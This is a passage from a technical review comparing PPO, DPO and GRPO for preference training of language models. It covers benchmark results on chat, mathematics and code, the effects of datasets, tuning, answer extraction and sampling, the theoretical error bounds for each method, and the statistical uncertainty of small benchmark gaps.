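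PPO's best overall score with UltraFeedback is 62.8, 1.8 points above DPO. But this score does not belong in the matched comparison, because PPO used a reward model five times the size of the language model, which gave it a source of knowledge that DPO did not have.

### Newer starting models

Ivison and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback comparison with Llama 3 8B, a newer and smaller base model. PPO led DPO by 0.8 points overall, 64.9 to 64.1. This lead warrants some caution because it comes from a single dataset and one sentence in the paper's text contradicts the table.

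Of two released Llama 3 models, the one trained with PPO again scored higher than the DPO model with an AI judge, by almost nine points, and lower on mathematics problems with checkable answers, by 3.5 points. Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Llama 3 Tulu V2.5 PPO 13B*, which describes an 8-billion-parameter model despite its title, lists a length-controlled win rate of 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and an accuracy of 61.5% on GSM8K. The institute's *Model Card for Llama 3 Tulu V2+DPO 8B* lists 13.9% and 65.0%.

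These two models are not a matched pair. The figures on the cards don't exactly match those in the paper, and the cards describe the preference data differently. Still, PPO lacks the advantage in mathematics that it had with Llama 2, while its advantage on AlpacaEval 2 is as large as before. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the group's early attempts to move PPO to other base models had gone less well than its work with Llama 2.

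The Allen Institute tested this more thoroughly in its next project, *Tulu 3* (2024). A team that included several of the same researchers trained an early version of the project's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on UltraFeedback, using the earlier PPO settings.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT model only | 55.7 |
| DPO | 55.2 |
| PPO, $\beta = 0.0325$ | 54.5 |
| PPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | 55.5 |
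| Length-normalised DPO, three passes | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO, one pass | 57.3 |

PPO's lead has shrunk to 0.3 points in its better run, and in the other run it trails DPO by 0.7. None of the PPO runs beat the SFT model. The best result came from a variant of DPO that divides each response's implicit reward by its number of tokens. That variant gained 3.9 points when the team made one pass through the data instead of three, which is over five times PPO's average lead in the 2024 comparison. (The averages in *Tulu 3* come from a different set of benchmarks, so only the differences are comparable.)

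Later in the same project, the team ran a more controlled comparison on a newer preference mixture. The team trained a reward model on the pairs it had used for DPO, gave PPO the same prompts and tried several KL penalties. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledged that more work might have raised PPO's score. It chose DPO for preference training and kept PPO mainly for tasks with checkable answers.

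*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, similarly reports that PPO with a Polish reward model brought no improvement over DPO. It gives no scores for that comparison, so it adds little beyond another case where PPO showed no advantage.

### Datasets against algorithms

The choice of dataset changed the results much more than the choice of method did. Where Ivison and colleagues cut a dataset down for the matched comparison, the last column shows DPO's score with all of its pairs.

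| Dataset | DPO | PPO | DPO, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | – |
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | – |

PPO and DPO rank the five datasets in the same order, and with both methods the best dataset is 6.3 points ahead of the worst. With DPO, the average difference across all pairs of these datasets is 2.9 points, about four times the average difference between the two methods.

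On all three cut-down datasets, DPO trained on the full data also beat PPO trained on the smaller version, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. This comparison reflects a realistic choice for a developer, because DPO can process several times as much data in the time PPO needs. It isn't a fair test of the algorithms, though, since PPO might have gained from the extra pairs too.

Lambert drew the same lesson in Interconnects, writing that algorithm variants normally differ less than popular preference datasets do. He also wrote that people had told him privately that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", though he did not name the benchmarks. The group had set out to see whether it could reproduce such an advantage. Moving from the SFT model to DPO on the full HH-RLHF data added 1.3 points, switching to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, and switching from DPO to PPO added 1.2.

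A later overview, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sums up the study as an 8% improvement from better data against 2.5% from PPO. Better data did help more, but both numbers are maximum gains from the study's abstract, and the 8% is for instruction following and truthfulness while the 2.5% is for mathematics. The average gains of 2.9 points from better data and 0.7 from PPO are a fairer comparison and lead to much the same conclusion.

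## Do coding and mathematics tests avoid these problems?

Coding and mathematics tests that use a fixed check avoid the AI judge's biases, but their scores depend on other details of the setup. These include how a script finds the answer in the response, how thorough the test cases for code are, how many tokens and attempts the model gets, and whether the model has seen the problems before. Any of these can change the gap between PPO and DPO.

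### What a fixed check leaves open

A script has to find the answer in a response before checking it. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and scored them in two ways. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, while flexible extraction takes the last number in the response. Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible extraction, so most of the answers that strict matching rejected were correct but in the wrong format.

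Answer extraction can also create a gap between training methods. With strict matching at 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and further supervised fine-tuning scored 76.4%. With flexible extraction, SimPO fell to 80.9%, probably because some responses mention another number after the answer, and the fine-tuned model rose to 80.3%. SimPO's lead shrank from 9.4 points to 0.6.

The weak point in scoring programs is the tests, because a wrong program can pass if there are too few of them. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, scored their models on HumanEval with its original tests and with a larger set. With the larger set, the score of a model trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model, fell from 78.0% to 70.7%, and that of a model trained with DPO's loss fell from 75.6% to 68.9%. The GRPO model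 still scored higher, but roughly one in ten of the programs that had passed the original tests turned out to be faulty. Weak tests do more harm when they also supply the training reward, because the model then learns from wrong programs marked as right. *CodeContests+* (2025) found that better test cases improved the results of reinforcement learning on code.

Token limits can cut off long answers, and an unfinished solution normally gets no credit. A training method that makes the model write more can therefore lower its score under a tight limit and raise it under a generous one.

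The number of attempts matters even more. Coding papers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose one model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, while a second has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model leads by 30% to 10%. With ten attempts, the first model still scores 30%, but the second scores 65%.

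Real comparisons show the same reversal. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a basic version of PPO solved 4.3% of problems with ten attempts, compared with 0.9% for the SFT model. With a thousand attempts, PPO solved 7.7% and the SFT model 12.0%. (These percentages are consistent with the dataset's 117 validation problems, in which case 0.9% would be a single problem.) More attempts can also widen a gap or close it. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, *F-GRPO* (2026) reports that its modified GRPO led the ordinary version by 0.9 points with one attempt and by 5.6 with 32. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), three versions of GRPO scored between 76.5% and 77.8% with one attempt, and all reached 95.0% with 256.

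One likely reason is that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which helps a single attempt more than the hundredth. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the randomness of the model's word choices fell sharply during mathematics training in every run that used fresh responses, with either the DPO or the GRPO loss.

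Contamination is harder to measure. Many test problems and their solutions have been on the public web for years, so a model may have memorised some of them before preference training began. PPO and DPO models that start from the same SFT model share this advantage, but one method may make the model more likely to reproduce memorised solutions. The usual remedy is to test on recent problems. *CodeContests+*, for example, used only LiveCodeBench problems dated from August 2024 to February 2025.

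### When longer answers deserve higher scores

In mathematics, the extra text in a longer response is often the working that produces the answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 has to produce 408 in a single step if it replies at once, but if it writes out its reasoning, it can calculate 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of four-step problem 40% of the time when it answers immediately. If it writes the steps out and gets each one right 95% of the time, its accuracy is

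$$0.95^4 \approx 81\%$$

The 41-point gain is real even if the response is ten times as long. Controlling for length here would remove the effect of the skill the test is meant to measure.

Yamashita and colleagues tested an untrained Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 420 mathematics problems that also came with instructions about the form of the answer. The model got 13.8% of the answers right with its thinking mode off, and 25.0% with thinking on and a limit of 16,384 tokens. However, the share of responses that followed all the instructions fell from 31.2% to 25.2% when thinking was on.

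Researchers concerned about how many tokens long answers use can give both models the same token budget and compare their accuracy. A model can still benefit from reasoning, but wasted tokens use up its budget.

Not all the length in reasoning training is useful. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports longer responses from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that averages its loss over tokens, than from GRPO, which averages over whole responses. Part of a difference in length can therefore come from how the loss is averaged. Training can also make responses too short. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO on newly generated mathematics responses without updating the reference model, the responses became very short and the model got fewer problems right.

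### PPO's lead in competitive programming

Xu and colleagues published the best-known coding comparison of PPO and DPO in 2024, alongside their inconclusive results on dialogue. They trained Code Llama, a family of open models for programming, on APPS, a set of problems from competition websites at three levels of difficulty, and reported pass@5 scores.

| Model size | Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
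|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| | Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every model size and difficulty level. The larger gaps are too big to be chance, because APPS has 1,000 introductory test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. At 7 billion parameters, the SFT model scored slightly higher than PPO, but those differences are small enough to be chance. Iterative DPO scored below the SFT model in all nine comparisons, so the training didn't improve the model and often made it worse.

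The results on CodeContests were more extreme. Each 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, a script ran them on the example tests in the problem description, and ten went on to the hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. AlphaCode, a larger system built specially for such problems, solved 16.4%.

CodeContests has only 165 test problems. PPO solved 37 of them (22.4%) and the SFT model solved 25 (15.2%). The difference of 12 has a standard error of about seven if the two results are independent, so PPO's lead over SFT is suggestive but not conclusive. Its lead over both forms of DPO is far too large to be due to chance.

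### What the coding gaps measure

These are real differences in the ability to write working programs, and a judge's preferences could not have caused them. But they can't be attributed to the choice between PPO and DPO alone, because the two methods also differed in data, amount of training and tuning.

PPO's reward came directly from the test cases, with 10 for a program that passed them all and 0 for any other. There was no learned reward model, so PPO could not pick up a length bias from one or exploit its errors. The result may therefore be poor evidence about chat, where PPO depends on a reward model that is often its weakest part.

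To build DPO's preference pairs for APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and used the test cases to mark them as correct or incorrect. If none was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. This probably happened often, since the 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved only about 15% of the test problems within five attempts. The training problems may have been easier for it, but many of the chosen programs must still have been ones the model would never have written itself. On CodeContests, ordinary DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset and none from the model.

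PPO training made 16 passes through the problems. The model wrote new programs on each pass, so it learned from at least 16 attempts per problem. DPO training stopped after one pass because its results were already getting worse.

The DPO model's score of zero on CodeContests is well below the SFT model's 15.2%, so training made the model worse. Xu and colleagues observed that the DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code, which suggests that training collapsed. The score shows that this DPO run failed, but not how well DPO performs when training succeeds.

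The collapse could still be evidence against DPO if DPO collapses more easily. Another experiment, with the 13-billion-parameter model on APPS, suggests that it does. PPO averaged 15.1% and DPO 12.8% when training used the SFT model as the reference. With the original Code Llama as the reference, which had not been fine-tuned on such problems, PPO still reached 13.8% but DPO fell to 0.24%. Changing $\beta$ made little difference to either method. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO's performance drops more when the preference pairs are unlike the model's own output. This is a practical advantage for PPO, but it may come from training on fresh responses rather than from PPO's update rule.

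PPO's results varied even more with its settings. Xu and colleagues began with a basic version that used batches of 64 responses, then added three changes one after another. Advantage normalisation rescales each batch's estimates of how much better or worse a response did than expected. A larger batch, normally 512 responses, makes each update less noisy. The last change slowly updates the reference model towards the model in training, which loosens the KL penalty over time. The scores are again pass@5 on APPS for a 34-billion-parameter model.

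| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

On introductory problems, the larger batch alone moved PPO from just below the SFT model to above it. Basic PPO did much worse than iterative DPO at all three levels, so a researcher who tested only basic PPO would have ranked iterative DPO above PPO. The three changes added 26.4 points on introductory problems, more than PPO's final lead of 10.2 points over iterative DPO.

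Xu and colleagues also tuned DPO somewhat, trying several batch sizes and reporting the best. But they set out to find what makes PPO work, and did no similar search for what makes DPO work on code. An equal search can produce a different ranking. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave each of 17 algorithms the same tuning budget. DPO, run on fresh responses, placed in the top group and PPO did not, though they tested only summaries and dialogue.

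### Later comparisons with the same data

Most work on reasoning since 2025 uses GRPO instead of PPO. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, which replaces PPO's value model. GRPO seems a fair substitute for PPO on small tasks. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), their reward scores on an arithmetic puzzle were close after 250 training steps, at 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO.

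When rewards are simply right or wrong, GRPO turns out to be close to DPO as well. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update from that prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_{\text{correct}} - \bar s_{\text{incorrect}}\big)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average change to the network's parameters that would make such responses more likely. The update makes correct responses more likely and incorrect ones less likely, and it is strongest when half the group is correct. DPO's update is also a contrast between a chosen and a rejected response, with a different weight. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two updates match apart from this weighting, if one ignores the clipping that GRPO takes over from PPO. So if both methods learn from the same fresh responses,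 their results should be similar.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. A copy of the model wrote the responses, and the DPO runs differed mainly in how often that copy received the latest weights. Offline DPO never updated it, semi-online DPO did so every 100 or 10 steps, and online DPO did so at every step. A program checked the answers in all the runs. The numbers in brackets are standard errors.

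| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% (1.6) | 33.9% (0.6) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% (1.6) | 36.4% (0.6) |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% (1.2) | 39.3% (0.4) |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% (1.1) | 39.4% (0.5) |
| Online DPO | 58.7% (1.2) | 39.6% (0.5) |
| GRPO | 58.1% (1.3) | 38.8% (0.5) |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points on Math500 and 3.2 on NuminaMath, with the same loss, source of problems and checker. Online DPO and GRPO were within a point of each other. Together, these results are the best evidence that fresh responses matter more than the choice of algorithm. The responses needn't be perfectly fresh, because training worked as well when the copy of the model that writes them was updated every 100 steps as when it was updated at every step. The standard errors cover variation between sampled answers but not between training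 runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of iterative DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO to the separate preference model that labels each new round of responses. This can't explain the gap in the mathematics result, where the same program labelled the offline and online responses.

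Lanchantin and colleagues saw a similar pattern on chat, where a reward model supplied the labels. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 53.2% for offline DPO, 75.2% for GRPO and 83.1% for online DPO. But after training only on chat, the online DPO model's score on the Math500 mathematics test fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Ivison and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with PPO.

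Yamashita and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO's loss on code, closely matching the amount of generation. Both methods used eight newly generated programs per problem, the same tests and one update per batch. In each DPO pair, one program passed every test the other passed and at least one more. GRPO's reward was either all-or-nothing or the share of tests passed.

| Test | Model | GRPO, all-or-nothing | GRPO, share of tests | DPO |
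|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Qwen3-0.6B | 41.5% | 42.5% | 39.7% |
| MBPP | Qwen3-4B | 66.5% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| APPS, introductory | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 23.6% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.6% |

GRPO led in every row, but by at most 2.8 points. The larger of its two leads on HumanEval was four problems out of 164. DPO led by 61.0% to 57.1% on a test of following several instructions at once, which a script also checks. These gaps are much smaller than those Xu and colleagues found, which suggests that much of PPO's advantage in 2024 came from its data and settings.

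Comparisons that don't give DPO fresh responses still show large gaps. In hardware design, for example, *HLS-Seek* (2026) built DPO's pairs from the same 1,013 applications it used for GRPO, and DPO's quality score stayed flat at about 0.2. However, the score came from the reward model used to train GRPO, so the test favoured GRPO.

*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that offline training is a strong alternative for reasoning because generating all the responses in advance uses the hardware much more efficiently. But it acknowledges that a model trained this way can't build on its own discoveries to find more complex lines of reasoning. None of these papers tests whether offline DPO would catch up if it used the saved computing time for more problems or responses.

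### Does the order change with model size?

Results varied with model size in the two studies that trained models of several sizes, but neither shows conclusively how size affects the comparison between PPO and DPO. In Xu and colleagues' results, PPO was ahead of iterative DPO at all three sizes, while its position relative to SFT changed from about level at 7 billion parameters to clearly ahead at 34 billion.

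A model that rarely succeeds gives reinforcement learning little to work with. If every response in a GRPO group is wrong, or every one is right, there is nothing to contrast. With a chance $p$ of success per response, this happens to a share of groups equal to

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight, a model that succeeds 5% of the time learns nothing from 66% of its groups, while one that succeeds 30% of the time learns nothing from 6%. PPO doesn't use groups, but it also needs some successes to learn from, so a stronger model should gain more from the same training.

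Li's results on GSM8K fit this account. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 34.0% and GRPO 32.5%. At 1.5 billion, GRPO led by 58.0% to 49.1%. Li did not match compute across methods, and GRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning at the larger size. Answer formats probably explain little of the lead, because strict and flexible scores differed by less than 1.4 points at that size. But the lead didn't carry over to MATH, a harder set of problems, where GRPO scored 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. An online method can also do much worse than DPO if its loss function is poorly chosen, since two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K.

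Li didn't run GRPO on the larger models, where the ranking of the offline methods reversed. SimPO was the worst at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, while supervised fine-tuning went from best to worst. The flexible scores show that part of this reversal came from answer format. DPO trailed supervised fine-tuning by 5.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and led it by 7.4 at 7 billion, so a ranking of methods on small models is a poor guide to their ranking on larger ones.

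## Can the measured gaps test the statistical theory?

A gap of one to three points between PPO and DPO can't confirm or refute the theorems about the two methods. The theorems describe how much true reward a model loses under stated assumptions, and most of them allow for either method to do better. A benchmark gap combines the true difference with the effects of the judge's biases, tuning and chance. Experiments with a known reward come much closer to testing the theorems, but even the theory papers include few of them.

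### What the theorems predict

Most of the theorems compare DPO with two-stage learning, which fits a reward model and then finds the best language model for that reward. PPO is the usual way to attempt the second stage, but the theorems generally assume that training finds the exact optimum. They leave out batch size, advantage normalisation and the other practical details that determined whether PPO worked on code.

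Xu and colleagues compare the sets of models that each method could produce from the same pairs:

$$\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}} \subsetneq \Pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

DPO's derivation matches each reward model with a language model that has the same loss, so every model that PPO can reach by maximising a fitted reward model also minimises DPO's loss. DPO's loss also has other minimisers that PPO can't reach.

To show that DPO has extra solutions, they use a prompt with three possible responses. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The only preference pair favours the first response over the second. If the trained model gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is

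$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\Big(1 + \big(\tfrac{b}{a}\big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

This reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$, however small $a$ is. A model that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the DPO loss. PPO can't produce this model, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives.

The example works only if the reference model gives the third response a probability of exactly zero, but language models calculate probabilities with a function that never returns zero. If the reference model gave that response one time in a million, some reward model that fits the single pair perfectly would score it highly enough for PPO to favour it too. The two sets of solutions would then be the same. Xu and colleagues' practical argument is more robust. Because PPO generates responses during training, the KL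 penalty can discourage unlikely ones that no pair covers.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, ask how fast each method's error shrinks as the number of pairs $n$ grows. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ known features. The language model is log-linear, meaning that a weighted sum of $d_P$ features determines its log-probabilities. The error is the shortfall in average true reward from the best possible model. Leaving out constants and a term for the KL penalty, it is proportional to

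$$\text{two-stage: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

The winner depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 features of each kind and $\beta = 0.1$, the formulas give these values:

| Pairs | Two-stage | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The crossover at 100,000 pairs shouldn't be taken literally, because the missing constants could move it a long way, and one of them grows exponentially with the size of the reward's weights. DPO's rate also holds only when $n$ is large enough, so it may not apply to the top row. If the experimenter sets $\beta$ to its best value for DPO, DPO's rate becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and two-stage learning does better when the reward has fewer features than the language model needs. But if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, two-stage learning keeps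 an error that more data can't remove, while DPO can reduce its error by lowering $\beta$ as the data grows.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that both networks can represent the right answer. They measure true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the result depends on which network is too limited:

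| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the best solution | Tie | DPO at least as good |
| Language model can't | Two-stage at least as good | Either can win |

When only the language model is limited, generating fresh responses during training, as online DPO does, doesn't always remove DPO's disadvantage. When the reward model and the language model are limited in exactly the same way, two-stage learning and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

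They also prove an advantage for two-stage learning when data is scarce, using a task in which the model writes only two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on just $k$ of $d$ features, and a reward model has to learn only that rule. DPO's model has to account for the possible second tokens when choosing the first, so its target combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities and may involve all $d$ features. The squared error in the learned reward is about $k\log d/n$ for two-stage learning and at least about $d/n$ for DPO.

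That advantage requires an estimator restricted to $k$ features, which is generally impractical to compute. A practical alternative penalises large weights, but its guarantee is only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO's lower bound applies once $n$ is at least about $d^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 50$ and a million pairs, the rates are roughly 0.0003 for the restricted estimator, 0.019 for the practical one and 0.001 for DPO. The practical estimator may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove that it beats DPO. Ordinary reward models use neither technique.

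In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study a language model that can't represent the true reward. They prove that DPO chooses the representable reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by its frequency in the data. The reward DPO learns therefore depends on which comparisons the dataset contains, even if the labels are unlimited and follow Bradley–Terry perfectly.

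In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a third of the time. The language model has a single adjustable number $\theta$, which makes the probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. The table shows what happens when $\beta$ is 10.

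| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare 1 and 3 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare 1 and 2 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.02 |
| Two-stage learning with the true reward | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.02 |

DPO leaves the model worse than it started when trained on pairs of responses 1 and 3, but matches two-stage learning when trained on pairs of 1 and 2. The general analysis uses an approximation that relies on a large $\beta$, which keeps the model close to the reference. Experiments on language models often use a $\beta$ of 0.1 or less, so the approximation may not hold there.

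Coverage also matters for DPO's guarantees, which require data that covers the responses of every model DPO might produce, including bad ones. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, a method that needs the data to cover only the responses of a good model. PEPO trains several models on separate parts of the data with a DPO-like loss, then favours responses to which all of them assign high probability.

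### True reward and the judge's choices

A benchmark would not measure the quantity in these theorems even if its judge were perfectly fair. Suppose model A's responses always have the same true reward as the baseline's. Model B's responses are one unit better on 80% of prompts and four units worse on the rest. The two models have the same average reward, so a theorem about reward counts them as tied. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 50% of comparisons with the baseline, and B wins

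$$0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-4) = 58.8\%$$

The nine-point gap comes entirely from summarising rewards in a different way.

Many of the bounds are also far too loose to predict a score. Barla and colleagues prove their guarantee for a setting where the method learns about each possible response separately. Their bound on the lost reward grows in proportion to the number of possible responses and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so no dataset could bring the bound below the range of the reward. The theorem still explains why an algorithm might avoid a certain failure, but it can't be used to predict how many points that would add on AlpacaEval.

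Real judges and real training runs add further differences. A measured gap between PPO and DPO can be written roughly as

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = \Delta_{\text{true}} + \Delta_{\text{length}} + \Delta_{\text{judge}} + \Delta_{\text{setup}} + \varepsilon$$

- $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ is the difference in quality that a fair comparison would find.
- $\Delta_{\text{length}}$ is the effect of the judge's length bias.
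- $\Delta_{\text{judge}}$ covers its other habits, such as a taste for bold text or for the style of a related model that labelled the pairs.
- $\Delta_{\text{setup}}$ covers differences in tuning, data and distance from the SFT model.
- $\varepsilon$ is random error.

Length control is meant to remove only $\Delta_{\text{length}}$, but it can also remove part of $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ when the extra text was useful, and its regression adds error to $\varepsilon$. Suppose PPO is truly one point worse than DPO but gains two points from length, one from formatting, and one from better tuning. PPO leads by three points before length control and still leads by one point afterwards.

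Tests scored by a fixed check remove most of $\Delta_{\text{length}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{judge}}$ but leave $\Delta_{\text{setup}}$, which was large in the best-known coding comparison. The effect of fresh responses is hard to assign to either the true gap or $\Delta_{\text{setup}}$. Fresh responses are part of PPO, so a developer choosing a method should count their effect in the true gap. But a theorist who wants to know whether fitting a reward model helps should give fresh responses to both methods.

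### The size of the random error

Suppose a judge gives a plain yes or no on each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and a model wins a quarter of them. The standard error of its win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{805}} = 0.0153$$

or about 1.5 points. Barla and colleagues report errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points for their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as this formula would predict.

The gap between two models is less certain than either score. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be $\sqrt{2} \times 1.53$, or 2.2 points, so only a gap above 4.2 points would be significant at the 5% level.

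The errors aren't independent, because both models answer the same prompts and face the same baseline responses. Some prompts are hard for both models, and others are easy for both. Pairing the verdicts by prompt removes this shared variation. Imagine that PPO wins on 220 prompts (27.3%) and DPO on 201 (25.0%). They both win on 120 prompts and both lose on 504, and none of those prompts can tell them apart. PPO alone wins on 100 and DPO alone on 81. The gap and its standard error are

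$$\frac{100-81}{805} = 2.4 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{100+81}}{805} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

Pairing reduces the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.7, but the gap is still only 1.4 standard errors from zero. With this much agreement between the models, a study would need about 2,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points, about 4,400 for two points, and about 17,600 for one. Researchers can calculate the paired error only if they keep the verdict on every prompt, which a table of win rates doesn't include.

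More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. Two runs of the same method can end with different scores because the data arrived in a different order or the model sampled different responses. If each method's score had a standard deviation of one point across runs, a comparison of one PPO run with one DPO run would have a standard error of 1.4 points even with unlimited prompts. Five runs of each would reduce it to 0.6.

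### What a small gap could decide

Even a perfectly measured gap of two points would not test most of these predictions. Xu and colleagues' theorem is compatible with any result because it describes which solutions exist, not which one training reaches. A DPO model could reach one of the solutions DPO shares with PPO, and PPO in practice could miss the optimum.

Nika and colleagues' rates are consistent with a gap in either direction, because the result depends on the numbers of features and on hidden constants, and nobody knows what these would be for a 13-billion-parameter network. If PPO leads by two points, the reward may need fewer features than the policy. If DPO leads, the dataset may be past the crossover, or the reward model may be unable to represent the true reward.

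The table from Shi and colleagues is more specific, but using it requires knowing which network is too limited before looking at the scores. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO can reverse a preference, but they don't estimate how often real datasets have the mix of pairs that causes it. A single benchmark gap can't show which network is too limited or how common that mix is.

A very large gap wouldn't necessarily refute a theorem either. The theorem's assumptions fail in practice, so a result that contradicts its prediction can always be attributed to that failure. Benchmarks can test a looser claim, such as that two-stage learning usually works better on language models, but this requires many comparisons with different models and data.

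### What the theory papers measured

Nika and colleagues ran no experiments and called for a large-scale empirical study to check their results. The other papers used very different measures, and only Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO itself.

Xu and colleagues built an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, and knew the best response to each prompt. The preference pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best responses. The task involved no judge and no text, so length and formatting can't have caused the result. The experiment shows that this failure can happen in training, but one small task is little evidence of how often it does.

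Xu and colleagues also looked for the effect on SafeRLHF, where DPO's safety rate was 55.4% when it started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions. Further supervised training on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. They attribute the gain to a better match between the model and the preference data. That may be right, but supervised training on safe responses also teaches safety directly. With iterative DPO, the rate reached 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after three. These figures don't depend on GPT-4's preferences, but they are still subject to the biases of the dataset's scoring models.

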